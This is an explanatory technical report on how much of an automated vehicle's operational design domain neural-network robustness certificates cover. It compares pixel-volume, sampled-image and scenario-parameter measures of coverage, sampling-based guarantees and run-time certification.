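# Measuring how much of a driving domain certified robustness regions cover

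## Certificates, driving domains and three ways to measure coverage

Automated vehicles use neural networks to make decisions from camera images, such as which sign is at the roadside or how far to turn the steering wheel. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose coefficients, called weights, are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer's rules. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to an image that are too small for a person to see but still change the class a network predicts or move the box it draws around an object.

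Test drives cannot rule out such failures because they test only finitely many inputs. Formal verification takes a mathematically described set of inputs and computes a guarantee for every one of them, including those nobody has tried. For networks that take images as input, the set is usually tiny, consisting of one photograph and everything very close to it. A car on the road encounters far more than the close neighbours of a few thousand photographs. This raises the questions of how much of the car's driving domain the proofs cover and whether to measure that coverage in pixels, images or driving conditions.

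### Local robustness certificates

To a network, an image is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one for each colour of each pixel, here running from 0 for dark to 1 for bright. Let f be a classifier, a network that assigns each image to a class such as "stop sign". A local robustness certificate for f at x is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images and ε, the radius, is the largest change the proof allows for. The inputs to which one certificate applies make up its certified region.

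A steering network g outputs a number rather than a class, so its certificate is a proof that |g(x′) − g(x)| ≤ τ for every x′ in the region. The tolerance τ has to be justified. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) derived τ from the free space beside a simulated car in its lane. At 20 mph, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees, held for 1.85 seconds, uses up the 0.668 metres available. This error is 0.0120 of the 70-degree steering limit, and they apply that tolerance to the average deviation along a route, not to a single frame.

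The distance in these definitions depends on the norm. Under the L∞ norm it is the largest change in any single value, so every pixel value may change by up to ε at once. Under the L2 norm it is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All inputs within ε of x form a norm ball. For a grey image of two pixels, the L∞ ball is a square of side 2ε and the L2 ball is a disc of radius ε. These are similar, but the difference grows with the number of pixels. The smallest networks that Ghalan and colleagues verified take images of 84 by 28 pixels in three colours, or 7,056 values. Brightening every value by ε keeps such an image inside the L∞ ball of radius ε but moves it √7,056 = 84 times ε in straight-line distance.

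*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) uses the L∞ norm, as does much other work on verification. The radii are small. One set of image-classification problems described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) uses 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, or one, two and eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness in an ordinary digital image. A much larger ε does not help a developer who worries about darkness or fog because, as Ghalan and colleagues point out, a ball big enough to hold the night-time version of a scene also holds images that no camera can form.

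A certificate shows that an output is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if a classifier is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) gives the extreme case of a classifier that answers "dog" to every input and is therefore perfectly robust but useless.

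### What a verifier proves and what it leaves open

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a set. It is sound if it never claims to have proved a property that is false. Most current tools use bound propagation. The program uses the trained weights to carry a range of inputs through the network layer by layer, which gives a range that contains every possible output. If that range is within the tolerance, the certificate holds.

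The computed range may be wider than the true one but never narrower. For example, suppose a network has one input between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons that each copy the input, and an output equal to the first neuron minus the second. The output is always zero, but the simplest form of bound propagation tracks each neuron's range separately and ignores that the two are always equal. It subtracts the highest value of one from the lowest value of the other, and the reverse, and returns a range from −0.2 to 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.15, the proof fails even though the output never changes. Splitting the input range in half and bounding each half separately gives −0.1 to 0.1, which is within the tolerance.

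Stronger tools bound each neuron with straight lines, which keeps more of the dependence between neurons, and systematically split the problem into smaller ones, a method known as branch and bound. Tools of this kind, running on graphics processors, again did best in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report.

A run can end with a proof, with a counterexample (an input in the set that breaks the property), or with neither when time runs out. Undecided cases are common enough to matter. Ladner and colleagues give figures for one classifier of small photographs, tested with the competition's winning tool on 10,000 images at a radius of 2/255. The network classified 85.37% of the images correctly, and the tool certified 60.28% as both correct and stable. It left 14.33% undecided after 1,000 seconds per image, so the true share of correct and stable images could be anywhere from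 60.28% to 74.61%. Complete verifiers settle every case if they run long enough, but the problem is NP-complete for common network types, and the time needed can grow steeply with the size of the network.

So "not proved" means only that the verifier did not establish the property. Even a genuine counterexample need not mean that the car leaves the road. In one simulation by Ghalan and colleagues, a network kept its lane on an arterial road in fog and at night, yet received no certificate for either condition. The property they tested lets the strength of the fog or darkness vary from one point on the road to the next, in whichever pattern pushes the steering furthest. The simulator applies one strength to the whole road, so the network can fail the wider property and still keep its lane in the simulation.

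The proofs themselves may also be wrong. An algorithm can be sound on paper, but the tool that implements it may contain bugs. Many algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. The 2026 competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Ladner and colleagues still counted 94 results from the fourth-place tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner, which solved 3,164 problems.

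### The operational design domain

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses the definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016. That definition covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

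Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT had an unusually clear one. The permit that the California DMV (2023) issued in June 2023 allowed the system to drive without active human control on designated highways, in daylight, at no more than 40 mph. It excluded city streets, construction zones, flooded roads, and heavy rain or fog. (Mercedes has since left the system out of the 2026 S-Class in the United States, WardsAuto reports, and is working on a faster successor.)

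Even this short list leaves a lot open, such as how much rain counts as heavy. *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020), a post on a blog about autonomous-vehicle safety, lists further dimensions that can affect a vehicle's perception and planning: the state of the road markings, the kinds of pedestrians present, and whether the trees have leaves. It also treats an ODD as the designer's model of the world, which may not match actual conditions. For example, a car designed for dry weather and light rain in Las Vegas will occasionally encounter snow. ISO 34503, a *Road Vehicles* standard, sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions so that developers can write their ODDs in a common form.

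The ODD is also why a developer would want a coverage figure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a defined environment. Its claims concern the whole domain, but each certificate concerns one small region, so something has to connect the two. The need is becoming practical. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles takes a safety-case approach. A United Nations notice (2026) allows six months for objections before the regulation counts as adopted.

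### The coverage ratio

The natural way to connect them is a fraction:

coverage = μ(C ∩ D) / μ(D).

Here C is the union of all certified regions, D is the domain, and μ is a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set. C ∩ D is the part of the domain that the certificates reach. The verification literature already uses ratios of this form. In *PREMAP* (2024), a property counts as verified once the proved set fills a required proportion of the input domain's volume. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses the word "coverage" for a ratio with a different denominator, the volume of all inputs that produce the desired output. If those inputs fill a tenth of the domain, 90% coverage by this definition is only 9% of the domain.

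Anyone who quotes a coverage figure has therefore made three choices, stated or not. One is C, which depends on the verifier, its time limit and the exact network. Le and Cao trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but the share of test images certified at a radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. A developer who retrains a network has to recompute C from scratch.

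The other two choices, D and μ, are usually made together. The simplest option is to let D be every possible image and μ be volume in pixel space. This requires no driving data or assumptions about weather, but nearly all of that space is visual noise, and in thousands of dimensions a small ball has almost no volume.

A second candidate for μ is the distribution of images that driving produces, so that μ of a set is the probability that the next camera image falls in it. Coverage can then mean either of two probabilities. The covered fraction is the probability that a new image falls inside a region the developer has already certified. The certified fraction is the probability that a new image would receive its own certificate if someone ran the verifier on it. The certified fraction can be much larger, because the network's output may be stable around a new image that lies outside every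 region certified so far.

The remaining candidate measures coverage over scenario parameters, which are numbers that describe a driving situation, such as distance to an obstacle, speed or fog strength. This comes closest to how people write ODDs. However, a norm ball in pixel space is not a range of fog strengths, so the developer needs a model of how conditions produce images before a proof can apply to those conditions.

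A toy example shows how much coverage depends on μ. The domain is a unit square whose horizontal axis is distance to the car ahead and whose vertical axis is the brightness of the scene, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A verifier has certified four squares of side 0.2, which are L∞ balls of radius 0.1. They lie in a row with small gaps between them, and all span brightness 0.7 to 0.9. Their total area is 4 × 0.2² = 0.16, so coverage by area is 16%.

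Two fleets can use the same network and the same proofs but have different shares of their driving inside the certified squares. The strip between brightness 0.7 and 0.9 has an area of 0.2, and the certified squares fill 80% of it. A fleet that works around midday might do 87.5% of its driving in that strip, spread evenly across it, so the squares contain 0.875 × 0.8 = 70% of its driving. A fleet that works mostly at night might do 2.5% of its driving there, also spread evenly, so the same squares contain 2%.

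The figure is just as sensitive to the other conventions. Restricting the ODD to the brighter half of the square, as a daylight-only system might, doubles coverage by area to 32% without any new proofs. Measuring brightness by its square, which only changes the scale, raises coverage of the full domain from 16% to 25.6%.

The effect also appears in real calculations. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* divides a unit square of this kind into 62,500 small cells and estimates a classifier's chance of misclassification in each, using sampling rather than proof. A plain average over the cells gives 0.0030. Weighting each cell by the probability that the next input falls in it gives 0.0049, about 64% higher, because misclassifications are more common where inputs are more likely.

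## The view that certified balls cover almost none of the input space

If the domain is every image that a camera's pixel grid can hold, and coverage is measured by volume, then certified balls cover practically none of it, and no achievable amount of verification changes that. This is the most sweeping objection to basing a safety case on local certificates, and it holds for any network, verifier or road.

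### The volume of a norm ball

An image with d values between 0 and 1 is a point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and a volume of 1. The L∞ ball of radius ε around it is a smaller cube with sides of length 2ε, so its volume is

2ε × 2ε × … × 2ε = (2ε)^d.

If some pixels are nearly black or nearly at full brightness, part of the ball sticks out of the unit cube. The ball's share of the cube is therefore at most (2ε)^d.

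A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a common size in certification research, has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At ε = 8/255, a fairly large radius for this work, each side of the ball is 16/255 long, or about 6% of the range of each value. The ball therefore fills a fraction (16/255)^3072 of the input space, or about 10^-3694. For the 84-by-28 input of Ghalan and colleagues, which has 7,056 values, the fraction at the same radius is about 10^-8484.

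Certifying more images barely increases coverage. The volume of a union of sets is at most the sum of their volumes (the union bound), so N balls fill at most N × (2ε)^d of the cube. In the 32-by-32 case, a trillion certified images raise this bound from 10^-3694 to 10^-3682. Filling the cube would take at least 10^3694 balls.

Using larger balls does not solve the problem either. A trillion balls could fill 1% of the cube only if their sides were about 0.99 long. A ball of that size contains a slightly lower-contrast copy of every possible picture, so a network that gave the same output throughout it would classify a stop sign and an empty road identically at that contrast.

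For an L2 ball of radius r the volume is

π^(d/2) r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. When d is even, Γ(d/2 + 1) is simply the factorial of d/2. The formula gives the familiar πr² for d = 2. For d = 3,072 and r = 0.5, the denominator is the factorial of 1,536, about 10^4229, and the volume comes to about 10^-4390. Placed at the centre of the cube, this ball touches all 6,144 of its faces. It still misses nearly everything, because the corners are 27.7 away from the centre and the ball reaches only 0.5.

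The result also holds when pixel values are discrete. With 256 possible levels for each value, there are 256^3072, or about 10^7398, different colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. A radius of 8/255, or eight levels either way, leaves at most 17 choices per value. One ball therefore holds up to 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780, which is about 10^-3618 of the total. For the 84-by-28 input, the share is about 10^-8310.

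Some certificates for road images are much smaller than this. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) checks whether small changes to dashcam images make a perception system break safety and common-sense rules that it previously satisfied. At an L∞ radius of 10^-5, 96.82% of the test images passed, but only 6.21% passed at 5 × 10^-4 and none at 10^-3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all of these radii are less than one 8-bit level, so each certificate covers only one 8-bit image, the one at its centre.

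The covered share is also tiny when a few pixels may change drastically. *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) derives the exact volume of the smallest convex region that contains every version of an image in which up to t pixels take any value. For a grey image with k pixels, this region fills a share of the input cube close to t^k / k! when k is large. With 784 pixels, of which any five may change, the share is about 10^-1383.

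### From pixel space to the driving domain

We can accept this arithmetic, but drawing a conclusion about driving from it requires a further step. Cheng (2019) comes close to drawing that conclusion in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*. Cheng, who worked for the car-parts supplier DENSO, trained networks to find the centre of the car's lane in a road image. For each training image, the method builds a small box around the image's features, which are the numbers a late layer of the network computes, rather than around its pixels. It then computes bounds on the network's output over that box and penalises any part of those bounds that lies more than a tolerance Δ from the correct answer.

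Cheng proves that if the penalty falls to zero, the network's output for a new image is within Δ of the correct answer for a training image whenever all the new image's features lie within κ of that training image's. He adds that even a perfectly trained network would have proofs only around its training data, which are not enough to argue for its quality at points in the ODD far from that data. He also says that the penalty never approaches zero in practice, so even the guarantee around the training images remains a goal.

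Cheng's conclusion resembles that of the volume argument, but it rests on the concern that parts of the ODD may be unlike anything in the training set. That concern would remain even if the certified regions had a large volume. The formula (2ε)^d does not give the size of his regions, because two images can have nearly identical features and still be far apart in pixels.

Two other papers make this point about machine learning in general. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) says that a certifiable system would need global robustness, meaning stability around every possible input, but the proofs it discusses are local. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) says that one shortcoming of formal verification is that it guarantees nothing outside the range of changes it has checked.

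Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, go further and call efforts at robustness certification "necessarily futile". No classifier that gives more than one answer can be globally robust. If we move in a straight line between two images that it puts in different classes, in steps shorter than ε, the class must change at some step. The images just before and just after that step are within ε of each other, so neither can have a certificate of radius ε.

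For driving, whether certified balls cover almost none of the space depends on which inputs count. Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish three cases: every point in the input space matters, only points that satisfy some constraints matter, or inputs follow a distribution. They work with the first because, they say, rigorous verification methods implicitly assume it. The volume argument assumes it too. The share of the cube that certificates fill is the probability that a picture with pixel values chosen uniformly at random lands in a certified region, and such a picture looks like television static. Volume also doesn't show whether the inputs where a classifier has to change its answer are static or real photographs of a half-hidden sign.

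Images that no camera can form also count towards volume. Ghalan and colleagues rejected large norm balls because of these images, and their remedy is to verify regions of another shape rather than fill more of the cube.

### Making the certified volume larger

One line of research has treated certified volume as something to maximise. It builds on randomized smoothing, a technique that adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

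R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most frequent and second most frequent classes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 0.58. The developer estimates the probabilities from samples, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence rather than with certainty. It also applies to the noisy procedure, not to the original network.

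In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) add a projection step before the noise. They find the p directions in pixel space along which the training images vary most, keep only an image's coordinates in those directions, and rebuild an approximate image from them. This discards the image's coordinates in the other d − p directions, so changes along them cannot affect the classifier's answer. The certified region is therefore a ball in the p directions and extends to the walls of the cube in the rest.

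Suppose a network takes three-pixel images but looks only at the first pixel, and its answer is stable when that pixel changes by up to 0.1. The certified region is a slab 0.2 thick that spans the whole unit cube in the other two directions, so its volume is 0.2. An L∞ ball of radius 0.1 has a volume of 0.2³ = 0.008, which is 25 times smaller.

For the full method, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the volume inside the cube is at least

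[π^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1)] × R^p × (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−p),

where t reflects how far off-centre the region lies in the cube. The factorial in the denominator now grows with p instead of d, which makes a very large difference. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 photographs of animals and vehicles, they kept 450 directions. The median certified volume was 10^-3175, against 10^-4377 for ordinary smoothing, and accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.8%. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, they kept 150 directions. The volume rose from 10^-4280 to 10^-1578, and accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.4%. The projected figures are lower bounds, so the true volumes may be considerably larger.

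A 10^1202-fold increase in certified volume, as on CIFAR-10, would make the region about 2.5 times as wide in each of the 3,072 dimensions if it were spread evenly. The widening is very uneven, and whether it matters for driving depends on its direction. Pfrommer and colleagues describe the added inputs as perpendicular to the data manifold, the set of realistic images. A typical added input is the original photograph overlaid with a speckled pattern that natural photographs do not contain. In the directions that the classifier does use, the certified radii are similar to those of ordinary smoothing.

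The region therefore extends hardly any further towards a photograph of a different scene. It may include some extra real images, such as the same view with different sensor noise. But a photograph of another junction, or of the same junction at night, would normally fall outside the region because it would differ by much more than R in the retained directions.

The extra volume is useful for security because projection removes a network's weakness to changes along the directions in which images vary least. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected network with changes confined to those directions. These attacks succeeded about as often as standard ones when the permitted change was roughly four times as large, and many of the altered pictures were still easy for a person to recognise.

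When volume is used to measure driving coverage, though, a network can score higher by ignoring parts of its input. At the extreme, a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input has a certified volume of 1. Directions with little variation can also matter on a road. A distant pedestrian fills only a few pixels and adds little to the variation across a set of images, so a projection that drops low-variation directions might discard the pedestrian.

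Later work has mostly gone back to reporting the radius. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also smooths in fewer dimensions, by splitting each image into two smaller ones, but states its guarantee as an L2 radius for the original image. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) does compute volumes, because its method uses different amounts of noise for different pixels and produces stretched regions. The paper then takes the d-th root of the volume and drops the constants, which for an ordinary ball gives back its radius. It calls the result an auxiliary metric rather than a formal guarantee.

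In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) mention projection only as a fixed processing step that leaves the usual certificate valid. They report how many test images receive a correct certificate at a given radius, which for ordinary smoothing at radius 0.2 was 948 of 2,000.

### Realistic images fill almost none of the space either

The main reply to the volume argument starts from the manifold hypothesis, which Pfrommer and colleagues also adopt. Under this hypothesis, realistic images lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Such a surface has no volume in pixel space, just as an infinitely thin sheet of paper takes up none of a room. If the hypothesis is right, the images that driving produces fill exactly 0% of the cube, and so would a set of certificates that covered all of them and nothing else.

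File compression leads to much the same conclusion without the hypothesis. Suppose a program can store any realistic colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, without loss, in half of its raw 3,072 bytes. Each photograph needs its own file, and only 256^1536, or about 10^3699, files of that size exist. Realistic photographs would then make up at most about 10^-3699 of all possible images. Even if the program saved only a tenth of the space, the share would be at most about 10^-740.

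When D is the set of driving images, the numerator and denominator of the coverage ratio are both close to zero in pixel volume, but the ratio can be anything from 0 to 1. For example, the domain could be a straight line joining the centers of two opposite faces of a d-dimensional unit cube. Ten L∞ balls of radius 0.05, placed end to end, cover the whole line. They fill 10 × 0.1^d of the cube, which is 10% in two dimensions, 1% in three and 10^-3071 in 3,072. If the balls are moved sideways off the line, they still fill the same share of the cube but cover none of the domain.

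Ghalan and colleagues verify the blends between a clear image and a foggy image of the same spot, which form a straight line in pixel space. A line has no volume, so a proof for every blend on it adds nothing to the certified volume.

The share of pixel space that a ball fills also depends heavily on image resolution. The camera in their simulator records 640 by 480 pixels, and the software then crops and shrinks each image to 84 by 28. For the same road and car, a single ball at ε = 8/255 fills about 10^-1,108,150 of the space of full-size images and about 10^-8484 of the space of shrunken ones, which is larger by more than a million orders of magnitude.

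This reply shows that the volume argument does not undermine claims about driving, but not that certificates cover driving well. Whether they do depends on how far apart realistic images lie compared with the radii, which cannot be determined from volume. Judging coverage also requires some account of which images matter. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers want to know about all the "relevant" balls. No formal description of that set exists, so they often use the balls around a set of test images instead.

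The view still supports a narrower point, that finitely many small balls cannot justify a claim about all pixel inputs. If a safety case states that the steering command stays stable around every image the network could receive, a trillion certificates at ε = 8/255 cover at most 10^-8472 of the input space for an 84-by-28 input. This matters because a failing sensor or a corrupted data link can deliver images that no road scene would produce. A developer who wants a guarantee for those images needs one that does not depend on certifying individual balls, such as a fixed cap on the steering command, which holds whatever the image contains.

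## The view that coverage should be counted over images sampled from driving

A car's camera will never record most of pixel space, so another way to measure coverage is to count images produced by driving instead of measuring volume. The result can be either a covered fraction or a certified fraction. For the same network, the covered fraction can be close to 0% while the certified fraction is 90%.

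### Two fractions from one test

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 images at random from a fleet's driving, and a verifier certifies 9,000 of them at an L∞ radius of 2/255. The developer then draws 10,000 more and finds that none of them lies inside any of the 9,000 certified balls. An image is outside a ball if even one pixel value differs from the certified image's by more than 2/255, and photographs of two different streets differ by more than that at almost every pixel.

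If none of 10,000 new images falls inside an existing certified region, the developer can be 95% confident that the covered fraction is below 0.03%. But if the verifier runs on the new images, it will certify about 9,000 of them, as it did in the first batch, because both batches come from the same driving. The certified fraction is about 90%, give or take 0.6 percentage points.

Certifying another ball can raise the covered fraction, though by an amount too small to measure, whereas testing another image only narrows the margin of error on the certified fraction, which does not depend on how many proofs the developer has collected.

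Most papers report "certified accuracy", which concerns the certified fraction. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the probability that an image drawn from the data distribution is correctly classified and robust at radius ε. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a certificate establishes this. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses the simpler ratio |S|/|X|, where X is a dataset and S is the set of certifiably robust images in it. Neither calculation takes into account whether one image lies inside another image's ball.

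Certified accuracy can be well below the certified fraction because it excludes images that the network classifies stably but wrongly. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report both figures for a classifier of everyday photographs from ImageNet. Randomized smoothing certified 70.06% of the images at an L2 radius of 0.14, but only 56.08% were both certified and correct, so about one in five certified images was misclassified.

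### From a sample to a guarantee

The margin of error above applies to one radius, fixed in advance. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) derives a guarantee that holds for all radii at once and accounts for the network's confidence in its answer.

Their method starts with a robustness oracle, which is any program that takes an image and returns the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. A complete verifier can compute that distance as precisely as needed, given enough time. Bound propagation gives a distance that is safe but may be too short. An attack algorithm searches for a nearby image that changes the network's classification, and the distance it gives may be too long because the search can miss a closer image.

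The network also assigns a confidence between 0 and 1 to its chosen class. Each image x, however many pixels it has, thus becomes a point with two coordinates:

q(x) = (robustness of x, confidence at x).

For a radius ρ and a confidence level κ, a counterexample is an image with robustness below ρ and confidence of at least κ. On a chart with robustness on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical, counterexamples lie to the left of ρ and at or above κ, in a region that Blohm and colleagues write as R(ρ, κ). The developer wants to show that images from driving rarely fall in this region.

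An ε-net is a finite set of points with at least one point in every such region that has probability ε or more. Here ε is a probability, and ρ is the radius. If the sampled images form an ε-net and none of them lies in R(ρ, κ), then that region has probability below ε. The same sample can be used for every choice of ρ and κ.

The number of random images needed to form an ε-net depends on how flexible the regions are, which is usually measured by their VC dimension. This is the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset, and here it is 2. Suppose one image has robustness 0.01 and confidence 0.6, and another has robustness 0.02 and confidence 0.9. We can choose ρ and κ so that the region contains only the first, only the second, both or neither. This is impossible with three points, because any region that contains both the most robust point and the least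 confident one contains all three.

A random sample of s images is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

s ≥ [2 / (ε ln 2)] × [ln(1/δ) + d ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))],

where d is the VC dimension. For ε = δ = 0.01, the first bracket is 288.5 and ln(1/δ) is 4.61. Since s appears on both sides, we can solve the inequality by repeated substitution. Putting s = 5,000 into the right-hand side gives 6,644, putting 6,644 in gives 6,808, and the values settle at 6,824 images.

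The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, classes or weights, so a camera with 640 by 480 pixels needs no more sampled images than one with 84 by 28, although each call to the oracle takes longer. A few thousand images are enough, even though no achievable number of balls could fill pixel space, because the claim is much weaker. It allows fragile images anywhere in pixel space, provided that driving rarely produces them. Most of the sample is needed only so that ρ and κ can be chosen afterwards. For a single pair fixed in advance, 459 images without a counterexample would support the same conclusion, since 0.99^459 is just under 0.01.

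A bound on the probability of R(ρ, κ) is not very informative if the network rarely reaches confidence κ. Blohm and colleagues therefore use the same sample to show that the network reaches κ on at least a fraction p_min of images. The probability that a confident image is a counterexample is then below ε/p_min. Allowing for errors in both steps raises the required sample to 7,042 images. If at least a quarter of images reach κ, the bound is 0.01/0.25 = 4%. With a sound verifier as the oracle, more than 96% of confident images would then have a certificate of radius ρ.

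The drawback is that the weakest image in the sample determines ρ. For each confidence level, the method reports the smallest robustness among sampled images with at least that confidence. In the earlier example, one image in ten had no certificate at 2/255. Unless the network was unsure about all of those images, the method would report a radius below 2/255, possibly close to zero, instead of a certified fraction of 90%.

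### Tests of the guarantee and its sampling assumption

Blohm and colleagues tested the method on 40 networks that classified either MNIST handwritten digits or small CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks had between 39,000 and 9.5 million weights. In each trial, they computed the guarantee from one set of images and checked it on 10,000 others. The results were consistent with the guarantee in 211 of 230 trials. In the worst case, 1.7% of confident test images were counterexamples, above the bound of 1%.

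In 150 of these trials the oracle was an attack, which proves nothing, so "robust" meant only that the attack had found no closer adversarial example. The other 80 trials used bound propagation, all on digits, and 78 of them were consistent. Each of these 80 trials sampled 31,635 images, which took about 8 minutes for the smaller network and 4 hours for the larger one on a desktop computer.

The theorem assumes that the sampled images are drawn independently from the same distribution as future images. Blohm and colleagues only approximated this, by adding random noise to images held back from training, and they suggest that the mismatch may explain some of the failures. A carmaker would find the assumption harder to meet, because each frame of driving video is nearly identical to the one before. At 30 frames per second, 6,824 consecutive frames cover less than four minutes on one road. Independent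 draws would have to come from separate moments across all the driving in the ODD.

Conditions may also change after the developer has taken the sample. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The bound then becomes

(ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ).

With ε = 0.01 and p_min = 0.25, a Λ of 0.05 raises the bound from 4% to 30%. If snow appears in a fifth of later driving but nowhere in the sample, Λ is at least 0.2 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

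### Variation between images and between networks

A certified fraction at one radius does not show how quickly the fraction falls at larger radii. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues address this by finding a critical ε for each correctly classified image, the largest radius at which the network provably keeps the right answer. They run a complete verifier at several radii in parallel and use whichever result arrives first to narrow the search. The certified fraction at any radius is then the share of images with a critical ε at least that large.

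They did this for 12 digit classifiers. For 11 of them, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. They found no statistically significant difference between training and test images. This somewhat supports reasoning from a sample to new images, but both sets came from the same collection of digits, so it is little evidence that such reasoning would hold after a change of season or city.

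The results were less clear-cut for traffic signs, the closest of their datasets to driving. Complete verification of some traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 networks took so much computation that they could not obtain precise distributions. Most adversarially trained networks, which are trained on deliberately altered images to improve robustness, did not fit a log-normal curve.

The shape of the distribution of radii matters if a developer wants to estimate how many images are extremely fragile without finding them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, tested whether approximate radii for 100 images per network followed a normal distribution, and 25 of 34 networks passed. But normal and log-normal curves can look alike in the middle and differ at the extremes, where a sample of 100 contains very few images. Counting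 fragile images directly is therefore safer than extrapolating from a fitted curve.

Differences between networks can be even larger. Le and Cao ran verification on the same 100 test images for ten digit classifiers that differed only in their random seed, with a limit of five minutes per image. The best and worst certified shares were as much as 83 percentage points apart. Raising the radius from 0.006 to 0.008 cut the average certified share from 81.6% to 22.3%.

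Le and Cao also trained ten networks to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. At a radius of 0.0009, the networks certified an average of 39.1% of images, with a standard deviation of 11.8 percentage points. At the other radii the standard deviation was 5 to 6 points, not much more than the 4 to 5 that chance could produce with 100 images.

To see whether a seed that scores well on some images also scores well on others, they split the 100 images into halves and compared each network's results on the two. For digits the correlation was at least 0.966, so a network that did well on one half also did well on the other. For the Mars images it was as low as 0.311. Le and Cao object to choosing the seed with the best score, partly because this tunes the network to the test images. A developer who deploys one particular network could still choose it this way, but would need fresh images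 to estimate its certified fraction.

### Checking each image on the road

Even a reliable estimate of 90% coverage doesn't show which images make up the other 10%. Run-time certification identifies them by running the check on every image as it arrives. The car uses the network's output if the check succeeds, and otherwise switches to a fallback, such as another perception system or a controlled stop.

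The covered fraction no longer matters in such a system, because each new image becomes the centre of its own ball. The check also protects against disturbances that have already happened. If sensor noise or tampering has changed an image by at most ε, and the disturbed image has a certificate of radius ε, then the undisturbed image lies inside the disturbed image's ball and the network would have given the same answer for it.

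Liu and colleagues proposed a check of this kind in 2020. They noticed that correctly classified images tend to have larger certified radii than misclassified or attacked ones, so they rejected any image whose radius fell below a threshold. On one digit classifier, a threshold of 0.01 rejected 75% of ordinary misclassified images, at least 95% of attacked images and 3% of correctly classified ones. The method worked less well on CIFAR-10, where the radii of correctly classified images were almost indistinguishable from those of images altered by one common attack.

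Time was the main obstacle. A complete check at one radius took 11 seconds on average for a network with only about 100 neurons. Bound propagation took less than a second on the same network and, apart from those it put at zero, the radii it found were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones.

### Faster checks

Lipschitz-bounded networks make the check almost free. The Lipschitz constant L of a network limits how much its scores can change when the input changes by a given amount. If the designer builds the network so that L is known, the certified L2 radius is

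(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

With L = 1 and top scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the radius is 0.4/1.414, or about 0.28. The network computes these scores anyway.

In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) applied this to street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Their networks label every pixel of an image as road, pedestrian and so on. The method computes how large a disturbance is needed to change each pixel's label, sorts the pixels from easiest to hardest to change, and counts how many a disturbance of a given total size could change. It takes less than 0.1 seconds for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while an earlier method based on randomized smoothing took 1,204 seconds per image.

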